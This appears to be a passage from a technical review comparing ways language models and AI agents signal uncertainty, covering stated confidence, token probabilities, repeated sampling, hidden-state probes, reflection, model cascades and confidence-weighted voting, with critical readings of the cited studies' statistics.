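The experiment compares the quality of three particular signals, and the numerical one happened to be poor. It does not show that a single number can't carry enough information. To calculate an AUROC, the predictor has to turn whatever it receives into one score per question. The sender could run the same predictor on its own hidden states and send only that score, and the AUROC would still be 0.874.

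It is hard to say why, because the paper includes the search agent's prompt but no prompt or formula for the number or the text, and no description of the predictor that used them. If the number was the model's stated confidence, a low score is unsurprising. Cacioli reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and a model with 1.5 billion is unlikely to do better. In a related test in the same paper, the probes on hidden states were trained on the uncertainty labels themselves. If the number and the text were not tuned in a similar way, part of the advantage of hidden states comes from training.

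The accuracy figures may also be less impressive than they look. A separate table in the paper classes 79% of its 600 questions as highly uncertain (78% of the easy ones, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones). If the predictor used the same labels, always answering "uncertain" would be as accurate as the text condition and more accurate than the number condition. The table counts a question as highly uncertain only if entropy is high and no group contains more than half the samples. The paper describes the predictor's labels as using only an entropy threshold, whose value it doesn't give. If that threshold is the same, dropping the second requirement would make the uncertain class at least as large. AUROC is the safer measure because it doesn't depend on the size of the classes.

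The same table contains figures that can't all be right. The samples for medium questions fell into 8.19 groups on average, with an average entropy of 0.759 on a scale where 1 is the maximum for 20 samples. But the entropy of $m$ groups can't exceed $\log m$, so the average could be at most

$$\frac{\log 8.19}{\log 20} \approx 0.70.$$

Shi and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of test questions for the carrier comparison. If they tested on a fifth of the 600 questions, with 79% of them uncertain, each AUROC would have a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.06. Sampling error that large probably wouldn't explain the lead of hidden states over the number, but it might explain their lead over the text. All the results come from one model. Shi and colleagues chose a small one to get a mixture of stable and unstable questions, but a larger model might write much better explanations.

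The researchers could find out where the doubt arises by resampling the answers while keeping one search query fixed. If the entropy fell sharply, the doubt came mainly from choosing the query, and if it stayed high, the doubt came from reading the results. They could then try to use the predictor to identify the stage as well as detect the doubt.

### Token probabilities and the text before the answer

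Most other comparisons test which signal best predicts whether an answer is right. The results conflict for stated confidence and token probabilities. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while in Kumaran's main test token probabilities were better at picking out right answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found little difference in AUROC in Gemma (0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for token probabilities), but stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.13 against 0.20).

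Some of the conflict comes from the measurement, because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it and researchers don't all use the same text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) isolated this effect in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. The study kept each model's answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when computing its token probability, corrected for length.

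| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence ranks the same answers better than one version of the token probability does and worse than the other does. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the signal with the better AUROC depended on which version was used, and the difference was statistically clear with both versions. The same was true for ECE in eight combinations.

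The two versions of the token probability have almost the same ECE, but their errors are mostly in opposite directions. The probabilities averaged 0.149 after the bare question, where they were mostly too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, where they were too high in all 20 cases. A receiver that learned in one context to reject answers with a probability below 0.5 would therefore make very different decisions in the other.

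Most of the change came from the instruction to reply with a short guess. With that instruction, token probabilities ranked answers about as well as stated confidence, even when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence. This is probably because a model given only the question may well begin a full sentence, which makes a bare "Germany" improbable no matter how sure the model is of the fact. When the models chose among lettered options, where the format is clear, which signal had the higher AUROC didn't change for any model.

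When a model is deciding whether to give its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer. Measured this way, token probabilities were ahead by an average of 0.055 in AUROC. The shift between contexts also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

A receiver judging another model's answer has a harder task. Kim and Kang supplied answers to the models and asked only for a confidence. On average, confidence in the reference answer was just 5.6 percentage points higher than in a plausible wrong answer from another model. It was lower in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. In one test, replacing one accepted form of a trivia answer with the reference form raised confidence by 11.4 points, so wording mattered more than correctness. Asking a second model how likely an answer is to be right is therefore a weak substitute for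 receiving the first model's doubt, at least with models of this size.

For the newest commercial models, stated confidence may now work better than token probabilities in at least one use. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compares two methods for having models grade other models' writing, for instance by deciding whether a summary is relevant. In the first, the model rates the writing on a short scale, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. In the second, the model gives a yes-or-no judgement and states its confidence from 0 to 100.

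On subjective criteria, where human raters disagree, the token-probability method performed better than stated confidence with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but worse with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Stated confidence's agreement with human ratings rose steadily from one generation to the next, while the token-probability method's agreement went up and down. The comparison covers only four models from one company, and the two methods use different questions as well as different signals.

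Hsiao also improved the stated numbers with a prompt that told the model it had been overconfident in the past and made it argue for both verdicts before choosing one. The warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement in calibration. On a set of fact-checking tasks, it lowered the newer models' calibration error by an average of 3.6 percentage points, while arguing both sides had almost no effect by itself. The full prompt reduced the accuracy of the older models' judgements by 1.8 points and slightly increased that of the newer models'.

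Users of commercial models often can't get token probabilities. According to Hsiao, Anthropic has never returned them for Claude, and Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens per position, compared with 20 for GPT-4o.

### Longer reasoning and more samples

Sampling works with any model that returns text, but each sample takes more compute. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether stated confidence would perform as well as semantic entropy if given as many tokens. They asked a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 270 factual and mathematical questions. They calculated semantic entropy from ten short answers sampled without reasoning. For stated confidence, they had the model reason up to a set token budget before answering, and if it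 stopped early, they added "Wait" so it would continue.

| Questions and signal | Tokens per question | Answers right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts: stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts: semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics: stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics: stated confidence after reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
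| Mathematics: semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, reasoning hardly helped the model answer correctly, but it made the stated confidence much more informative. In mathematics, the two signals are harder to compare because they score different answers. Semantic entropy scored short answers, of which a quarter were right, and the right ones were probably on problems easy enough to solve at a glance. Stated confidence scored a more even mix of right and wrong answers, and came close to semantic entropy at about 3,500 tokens.

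Podolak and Verma suspected that a model's stated confidence just summarizes the alternatives that appear in its reasoning, so they tested whether another model could extract the same information. GPT-4o-mini read the reasoning, listed the possible answers and predicted which one the original model would give. They used the entropy of that prediction as a measure of doubt. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the original model's stated confidence.

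The near-tie is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompt for listing the candidates instructed GPT-4o-mini to add the correct answer. This added nothing to the list when the model's final answer was right, but it could add an option when the final answer was wrong, and more options tend to mean higher entropy. Some of the accuracy of the reader's score could therefore have come from the answer key. The model's instructions also included reconsidering its confidence as it reasoned, so the text could contain plain statements such as "my confidence is high". The two measures of doubt had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful.

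Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no uncertainty it can report directly and has to generate alternatives first. The probe results described earlier are evidence against the strong version of this claim, since a probe could predict Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fairly well from its hidden states under a prompt that asked only for an answer. Both sets of results fit the narrower claim that the stated number reflects little of this information until the model has written at length. The reasoning text may therefore also be worth passing on, if the receiver can read several thousand tokens.

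Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared the signals when every sample includes full reasoning. They tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks. The table shows average AUROC.

| Signal | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
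| Agreement between 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement among 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average stated number, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement and stated number, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Two samples that combine both signals did better than eight samples with either signal alone. The combination is a plain average,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of samples that agree}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average stated confidence}),$$

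where the second term covers only the samples that gave the chosen answer. If two samples both say "Germany", at 90% and 80%, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925. If one says "Germany" at 90% and the other "United States", and the program picks Germany, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

Two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone leaves most answers tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Stated confidence was a weak signal on the subjects that were hardest for the models. On law questions, its AUROC from a single sample was 0.574, compared with 0.614 for two-sample agreement. The gap was larger on competition mathematics, at 0.664 against 0.826, though that comparison used only 60 problems.

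Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a much clearer advantage for repetition over stated confidence in agents that use tools. The agents answered HotpotQA questions by searching and reading a small set of documents. Mehta ran each agent five times on 100 questions, and after every run asked in a separate request how confident it was. Agreement between runs detected failures with an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B. The AUROCs for stated confidence were 0.52, 0.55 and 0.48, about chance, and adding it to agreement didn't help.

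This is hard to reconcile with the results from Del and colleagues, where a single stated number was a good signal. The separate request may be part of the reason, since an agent reviewing the evidence it gathered for its answer finds mostly support for it. The test was also small, with perhaps 20 to 25 wrong answers per model.

Unlike a confidence number, repeated runs show where an agent's behaviour first varies. Llama's runs first took different actions at the second step in 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. The step where runs first differ is a good place for a developer to start looking. But two runs can search differently and still reach the same answer, so the first difference doesn't necessarily affect the answer. Testing this would require changing the action at that step and checking whether the answer changes.

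Three runs cost $0.03 to $0.15 per question by Mehta's estimate, three times as much as one. If the agents answered only when all three runs agreed, three of the four models tested would answer 54–62% of the questions and get 87–88% of those right. For the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, the same rule raised accuracy only from 72% to 73%.

Agreement is also less useful when a model repeats its mistakes. In Mehta's tests, 61% of Claude's errors came on tasks where its runs were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. Graduate students collected 50 answers to each of many difficult science questions from models in the GPT-4.1 family. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1-mini did better when prompted to reason step by step, with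 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong.

Asking a different company's model doesn't fully solve the problem of shared errors. In a smaller check, Ding found that two of three Claude models picked the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would predict. On 50 of the science questions, agreement correlated more strongly with correctness than stated confidence did (0.31 against 0.21), but the comparison was inconclusive because the margins of error were far wider than the difference.

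### Probes and the difficulty of the question

Hidden-state probes usually have lower calibration error than stated confidence. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, they had lower error in all three subject areas tested, and probes that read the model's state after it had solved the problem did better than those that read it before. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probability. Forecasts stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time. The probe needs no extra text and can also be read during the reasoning, before the model has reached an answer.

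Comparing calibration favors probes, however, because they learn from graded answers, while the stated numbers are usually uncorrected. Correcting the stated numbers with the same graded answers would remove much of the gap on similar questions, so AUROC is a fairer measure. *Calibration Is Not Enough* reports AUROC for several signals, averaged over models, on science questions (SciQ) and on questions that include many obscure facts (PopQA). The last two columns give the study's measure of how much a signal changes when the answer's meaning changes.

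| Signal | AUROC, SciQ | AUROC, PopQA | Sensitivity to meaning, SciQ | Sensitivity to meaning, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Probe that reads the state after the answer | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
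| Probe that reads the state after the question | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The probe that takes the answer as input has the highest AUROC on both sets. The probe in the last row isn't given an answer, so it can only be estimating how hard the question is for the model, but it still outperforms stated confidence. In a simulation in the same paper, a signal based only on the difficulty of each question reached an AUROC of 0.83.

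*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separated information about a question's difficulty from information about whether an answer is right, in models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to a prediction that already took account of question difficulty, answer length and token probabilities, but they could still help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A difficulty estimate is useful to a receiver choosing which of many questions to check, but a receiver choosing between "Germany" and "United States" as answers to one question needs information about which is right.

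Probes also generalise poorly from one dataset to another, according to earlier work cited in *Not One Belief* (2026). That work found signals of truthfulness concentrated in the tokens of the answer itself. In the paper's own tests on conversations, the reading from a fixed probe on Qwen2.5-7B changed with the answer the model kept. A probe reading can therefore share the weakness of stated confidence, which often reflects the model's commitment to an answer more closely than whether the answer is correct.

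Only the companies that run Claude, GPT and Gemini models can use probes on them. Everyone else has to rely on stated confidence, written explanations, repeated samples and, for a few models, token probabilities.

### What each carrier offers a receiver

All the scores above measure how well a signal detects errors or unstable answers. The last two columns of the table are based on what each carrier contains and on the few tests of whether it correctly identifies where the problem lies.

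| Carrier | Access and cost | Who can read it | Location of the weak point | Cause of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Any model that returns text; a few tokens, but often more reliable after long reasoning | People and programs | None, unless the model gives a number for each step, claim or field | None, unless the model scores each cause separately |
| Written explanation | Any model that returns text; a few sentences | People and language models | Can name it, but often misses what affected the model | Can state it, but may be plausible and wrong |
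| Reasoning text | Models that show their reasoning; hundreds or thousands of tokens | People and language models, slowly | Shows alternatives the model considered; hesitant wording is a weak guide | Sometimes states it |
| Token probabilities | Open models and a few commercial ones; almost free | Programs | Marks uncertain words, which may reflect phrasing more than fact | None |
| Repeated samples or runs | Any model; the full cost of every extra run | People and programs | Shows competing answers and, for agents, where actions first differ | Indirect; sampling several readings of a request can separate ambiguity from missing evidence |
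| Hidden-state probe | Access to the model's internals and graded examples; then almost free | Programs | Can score every step, but single probes located faulty steps in mathematics no better than a guess from length | Only causes for which it had training labels |
| Hidden-state representation | Access to the internals and a compatible receiver | Only a model or program built to use it | Not tested in the carrier experiment | Not tested in the carrier experiment |

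## What AI agents do with the confidence and explanations they receive

A signal that detects errors well is only useful if the receiver acts on it and does better as a result. The carrier experiment by Shi and colleagues didn't test this, because its receiver only had to predict a label. Studies of working agents do, and they suggest that a confidence number can help an agent decide when to check an answer again or use a stronger model. None of these studies has cleanly measured what an explanation adds.

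### An agent that reads its own doubts

The fullest test comes from a Salesforce team. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, start from a problem with long tasks: an agent's early mistake goes into its record of the task, and later steps treat it as fact. They write the chance that a run is still free of critical errors after step $t$ as

$$P(V_t = 1 \mid h_t) = P(a_t \text{ correct} \mid h_t)\cdot P(V_{t-1} = 1 \mid h_{t-1}),$$

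where $V_t = 1$ means no critical error so far, $h_t$ is the history and $a_t$ is the latest action. If each step is right 95% of the time, the chance is down to 60% after ten steps. The formula leaves no room for repair, which is too pessimistic for many tasks (an agent that walks to the wrong cupboard can walk back).

In this method the receiver is the same model, one or more steps later. After every action the agent states its confidence from 0 to 1 and explains what makes it confident, what worries it, what information may be missing and which alternatives it considered. The number and the explanation both stay in its record, which the paper calls uncertainty-aware memory. If the number is below a threshold, usually 0.85 on these tasks, the program holds the action back and starts a reflection:

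1. It shows the model its proposed action, its confidence and its explanation, and asks for a new response that deals with those concerns.
2. The model produces three new responses in parallel, and revises each one up to three times if its confidence stays below the threshold.
3. The program groups identical actions and gives each action $a$ the score

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c^{(k)}\,\mathbb{1}[a^{(k)} = a],$$

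where $N$ is 3 and $c^{(k)}$ is the confidence attached to response $k$.

4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score and stores it with its new confidence and explanation.

Suppose two responses propose going to the shelf, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.85, and one proposes examining the desk again, with a confidence of 0.95. The shelf scores 0.55 and the desk 0.32, so the agent goes to the shelf even though the desk had the highest single confidence.

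Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 140 tasks from ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, and 140 from WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Method | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that reasons and acts | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Double-checks every action | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Samples six actions at every step and takes a majority vote | 69.5% | 37.1% |
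| Memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Memory and reflection | 74.3% | 42.9% |

### How much the explanation adds

With the memory alone, the agent solved only three more of the 140 tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came with reflection, but reflection gives the agent extra attempts as well as an explanation.

The majority vote, known as self-consistency, uses extra attempts without any report of doubt. It achieved more than half of the full method's gain (5.9 of 10.7 points on ALFWorld and 7.8 of 13.6 on WebShop). Reflection without memory beat it by 3.4 points on ALFWorld and by 1.5 points, or two tasks, on WebShop.

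Zhang and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that their reflection does more than simple sampling. They may well be right, but the explanation is only one of several differences between the two methods. Reflection also lets the model revise its responses, weights the votes by confidence, and concentrates effort on low-confidence steps. It also doesn't always use fewer samples, since three responses with up to three rounds each can mean nine attempts at a single step.

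The agent also wasn't especially selective about when it reflected. In a separate test of thresholds, in which it could see its full history, it reflected 35% of the time and completed 87.1% of tasks at a threshold of 0.80. At 0.90, the best setting, it reflected 77% of the time and completed 92.1%, with about twice as many model calls. When stated confidence clusters between 0.8 and 0.9, a small increase in the threshold can make the agent reflect routinely instead of occasionally.

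A case from ALFWorld is the best argument for having an agent explain its doubt. The task was to examine a bowl with a desk lamp, but the lamp wasn't on the desk with the bowl. The plain agent kept picking up the bowl, examining it and putting it back until it ran out of steps. On the seventh examination, it stated 95% confidence. The agent with reflection proposed looking around the desk again, with 80% confidence, and explained that it had already looked there and didn't know where the lamp was. In its reflection, it decided to search elsewhere, and it later finished the task.

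Unlike the bare "80%", this explanation identified the fragile point and suggested a way to recover. But the agent could already see the same facts in the history, so asking it to reconsider might have been enough.

The paper has no test that isolates the effect of the explanation. Its appendix describes one memory format with only the confidence number and another with both the number and the explanation, but reports no scores comparing them. No run kept the reflections and removed only the explanation. A good experiment would trigger reflection at the same steps, allow the same number of attempts, and either remove the explanation or replace it with one from an unrelated step.

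Zhang and colleagues also added the method to the planning stage of a research agent. When asked to estimate the size of Japan's market for elderly consumers, the planner drafted four searches at 88% confidence and listed five doubts, including whether it needed official population sources. After reflection, the plan had nine searches, including one for official statistics. Over 100 research tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the agent's average score rose slightly, from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results.

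### What reflection breaks

Reflection can turn a right action into a wrong one. In one run, the agent correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly below the threshold, which triggered reflection. The reflection raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, and the agent then searched a drawer and ran out of steps.

Of the 140 ALFWorld tasks, the plain agent succeeded on 89 and failed on 51. The full method failed on five of those 89 (5.6%) and succeeded on 20 of those 51 (39%). The paper reports these results as 3.6% of the earlier successes and 14.3% of the earlier failures, but those percentages are shares of all 140 tasks. A split of 20 to 5 would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.004), so the overall benefit on this benchmark looks real.

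Reflection can also distort an agent's stated confidence. In the threshold tests, more than 90% of reflections raised it, and the rise tended to be larger in runs that later failed. Confidence rose less in successful runs partly because it usually started near the top of the scale. But Zhang and colleagues also describe cases in which an agent starts with a justified doubt, invents a plausible solution and becomes sure of it, with its confidence rising from 0.5 to 0.9, for example. A rise in confidence after reflection is therefore poor evidence that the agent has fixed anything, and a receiver would benefit from keeping the original number too.

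The confidence stated at the last step still separated successful runs from failed ones on ALFWorld, with an AUROC of 0.968 for the full method and 0.913 for the plain agent. Calibration was best with memory alone, at an ECE of 0.109, compared with 0.174 once reflection was added and 0.306 for the plain agent.

### Keeping doubts in memory, tested on five models

Matsnev, whose agents scored doubts about the request separately, also ran a better-controlled test of the memory. The table shows the share of tasks that the single-score agents completed when the program deleted their confidence and explanations after each step and when it kept them.

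| Model | ALFWorld, deleted | ALFWorld, kept | WebShop, deleted | WebShop, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.5% | 68.5% | 31.9% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 72.9% | 70.8% | 23.0% | 8.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83.1% | 70.9% | 23.0% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.1% | 38.9% | 15.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.4% | 33.3% | 8.9% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.1 gained about ten points on both benchmarks, but the other four models all did worse on ALFWorld when they could see their doubts. Across the study's five benchmarks, average success fell from 28.6% to 27.8%. It would have fallen further if GLM-4.7 had not improved from 0% to 22.4% on a set of website tasks.

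With about 100 tasks and one run per condition, a ten-point difference is close to the largest that chance would plausibly produce. The safest reading is that leaving doubts in an agent's record does not reliably help across models. GPT-5.1 may be better than the others at using such notes, but a second run would have to confirm this.

### When the explanation is false

Nobody seems to have run the swapped-explanation experiment on reports of doubt, but Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, ran a similar one on explanations of answers. In their set-up, one model reads the evidence, answers a question and explains its reasoning. A second model, the verifier, receives the evidence, the answer and the explanation, then returns a final answer and a yes-or-no judgement of whether the evidence supports it.

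Zhang and Wu kept the evidence and the proposed answer fixed for 400 questions and changed only the explanation. The verifier received the original explanation, a harmless rewording, one of two corrupted versions, or no explanation. One corrupted version changed a key name, date or place, such as placing the mayor Fiorello La Guardia in Chicago instead of New York. The other changed the reasoning so that it pointed to a different answer. DeepSeek's V4 Flash model was used for both roles.

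Each cell shows how often the verifier's judgement of support differed from its judgement with the original explanation, followed by how often its final answer differed.

| Explanation | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% / 2% | 3% / 1% | 4% / 3% |
| Reworded | 4% / 1% | 1% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Name, date or place swapped | 41% / 6.5% | 34% / 2% | 55% / 15% |
| Reasoning points to another answer | 42.5% / 12% | 35% / 9% | 51% / 30% |

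False explanations changed the verdict far more often than they changed the answer. True explanations barely affected accuracy, which stayed within one percentage point of the result with no explanation on all three question sets. In this arrangement, then, an explanation mostly influences whether the next model accepts an answer, for better or worse.

A swapped entity changed the judgement more often when a question needed more facts. On MuSiQue, it did so for 37.5% of questions that needed two facts, 42.9% with three and 48.5% with four. The last group had only 33 questions, so that rise could be due to chance. The rise was more convincing for explanations pointing to another answer, which changed the judgement for 31.7% of questions with two facts, 54.0% with three and 54.5% with four.

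A changed judgement isn't always a mistake, because a verifier can reasonably reject an answer and explanation as a package if the explanation is false. When Zhang and Wu asked for separate judgements on HotpotQA questions with a swapped entity, the verifier still considered 90% of the answers supported, but only 12% of the explanations faithful to the evidence and 12% of the packages acceptable. A receiver that gets only the combined verdict might search again for an answer it already had.

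It is more worrying when the verifier accepts outputs it should reject. In a manual check of 42 properly corrupted explanations, the verifier had accepted 16 of the outputs. In a separate check, a person who didn't know the verifier's verdict looked at ten such outputs and rejected nine of them or marked them unclear. Of 100 unaltered explanations, 11 also contained false steps.

Part of the effect came from the instruction to check the explanation. Without it, corruption changed 10–22% of judgements. The choice of verifier model mattered even more. On HotpotQA, corruption changed 75–77% of judgements with a Qwen model and 28% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, it changed only 2–8%. R1 probably worked out the support from the evidence and gave the supplied explanation little weight. That protects it against false explanations but may also prevent it from benefiting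 from true ones.

All of these explanations support an answer, whereas an uncertainty explanation gives reasons to doubt it. A receiver might treat the two quite differently. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a model will check a stated reason against the evidence before acting on it, and researchers could use the same study design to test whether models check uncertainty explanations.

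### Passing hard cases to a stronger model

Confidence scores have a simpler use in a cascade, where a small, cheap model handles every case first and passes the doubtful ones to an expensive model. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this at Khan Academy, an education non-profit, on 2,100 cases that had each been rated by three experts. The small model judged whether a student had shown a particular piece of understanding in a conversation about a mathematics problem, and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. The program sent any case below a threshold to the expensive model.

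Agreement with the experts is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Small and large model | AUROC of small model's confidence | Cases passed on | Kappa: small alone | Kappa: cascade | Kappa: large alone | Saving over large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
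| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

Haiku's confidence correctly identified which cases should be handed to Opus. On the 7% that were handed over, Haiku's agreement with the experts was only 0.211, while Opus's was 0.471. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so it handed over nearly half of the cases, which removed much of the saving. Gemini Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, all close to 100.

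Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal decides whether a cascade works, because the Claude and GPT cascades were statistically indistinguishable from their large models and the Gemini cascade was clearly worse than its own. But the contrast is weaker than this suggests. The Claude cascade fell short of its large model by 0.017 and the Gemini cascade by 0.026, and Gemini's closed a larger share of the gap between its two models (61% against 53%). Even a crude three-value signal did far better than sending a random 13% of cases to the large model, which would close roughly 13% of the gap.

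The choice of small model can matter as much as the routing. Haiku alone agreed with the experts slightly more than GPT-5.4 alone did, at less than a quarter of the cost.

It is also unclear how much of this requires a model to assess its own answer. Haiku's confidence averaged 91% where the experts were unanimous and 83% where they were split, so it may partly reflect how hard a case looks. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that cascade studies compare their signals with token probabilities, random choice and trained routers, but apparently never with information from the question text alone. If a program could identify hard cases from the question, it could send them straight to the large model.

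Other signals can be useless for routing. *Do small language models know what they don't know?*, a 2026 paper on routing by token entropy, found that small models' right and wrong answers had the same near-zero average entropy, so no threshold could separate them.

A model can also pass a question on by declining to answer it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with different penalties for wrong answers and ordered them from most cautious to boldest. Each question went to the next model in order until one answered. On mathematics problems, this method got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per question, close to the 91.1% from a majority vote over 16 samples.

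The last model in that line was not penalized for errors and answered nearly everything the others had declined. Adding it raised the share of right answers by 1.4 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 3.1. It was right on only about a third of those questions, so the earlier models had good reason to decline them.

### Declining to answer

Models can use confidence to decide when to abstain without special training. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, then were given the same questions with an option to abstain. Their confidence in the first round predicted when they abstained in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of other factors, such as the question's topic. As in Kumaran's test of commitment, stated confidence helped predict abstention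 even after accounting for token probabilities.

The study also steered Gemma 3 27B's hidden states, and the model abstained less often when they were pushed towards high confidence and more often when they were pushed the other way. The study found the steering direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining and questions where it only barely preferred it. The direction may therefore contain some preference for answering as well as confidence in the answer.

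A model should abstain on the questions it is least certain about, and it should also require more confidence before answering the more serious a mistake would be, as in the exam scoring rule described earlier. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 and found that models mostly kept answering. Their stated confidence was useful, and a program that applied the right threshold to it would have avoided large losses that the models incurred by deciding for themselves when to answer.

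The two studies can be reconciled. Models abstain more on questions they are less sure of, but they don't adjust their confidence threshold for answering when the stakes change. In *Causal Evidence*, models did use their confidence when the prompt stated the threshold. So a developer who knows the penalty for an error should probably calculate the threshold and apply it in ordinary code, or at least put it in the prompt, instead of describing the penalty and relying on the model to calculate the threshold.

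### Votes, debates and confident wrong agents

When several models answer the same question, a program can weight their votes by confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the rule from a 2024 system called ReConcile as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_i w(c_i)\,\mathbb{1}[v_i = y],$$

where $v_i$ is the vote of model $i$, $c_i$ is its stated confidence and $w$ is a correction for overconfidence.

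The correction is meant to stop one overconfident model from outvoting two cautious ones. Suppose two models give the right answer with 45% confidence each, and a third gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence. A simple majority vote picks the right answer, but a vote weighted by uncorrected confidence picks the wrong one, by 0.95 to 0.90. If past results show that the third model is right 60% of the time when it states 95%, and that the other two are right half the time when they state 45%, the corrected weights favour the right answer by 1.00 to 0.60.

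*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports a 2024 comparison in which weighting agents' votes by corrected confidence worked slightly better than weighting them by uncorrected confidence or taking a plain majority.

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) shows the problem in a debate between two models, GPT-4o-mini and a Phi model. When they disagreed, the one with the right answer often didn't have the higher confidence. Uncorrected confidence gave a final accuracy of 80.1% on exam questions, and a standard correction called Platt scaling raised it to 83.5%. (The confidence in this comparison may have come from token probabilities, not from stated numbers.)

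Platt scaling fits a smooth curve that converts a model's raw confidence into an estimate of how often answers with that confidence are right. Like other rescaling, it normally leaves the ranking of a model's own answers unchanged, but fitting a separate curve for each model can change which of two models has the higher confidence. An agent choosing between models therefore needs a given confidence to mean the same chance of being right for each model. It isn't enough for each model's confidence to separate its own right answers from its wrong ones.

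Models may also make poor use of the confidence they see during a debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has agents exchange confidence scores from 0 to 10 with their answers, but warns that agents may ignore even accurate scores or change their minds in the wrong direction. It therefore trains agents both to state better scores and to use those they receive. When a debate does improve the result, the exchange may not be the cause. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains were unstable and often came from combining the answers.

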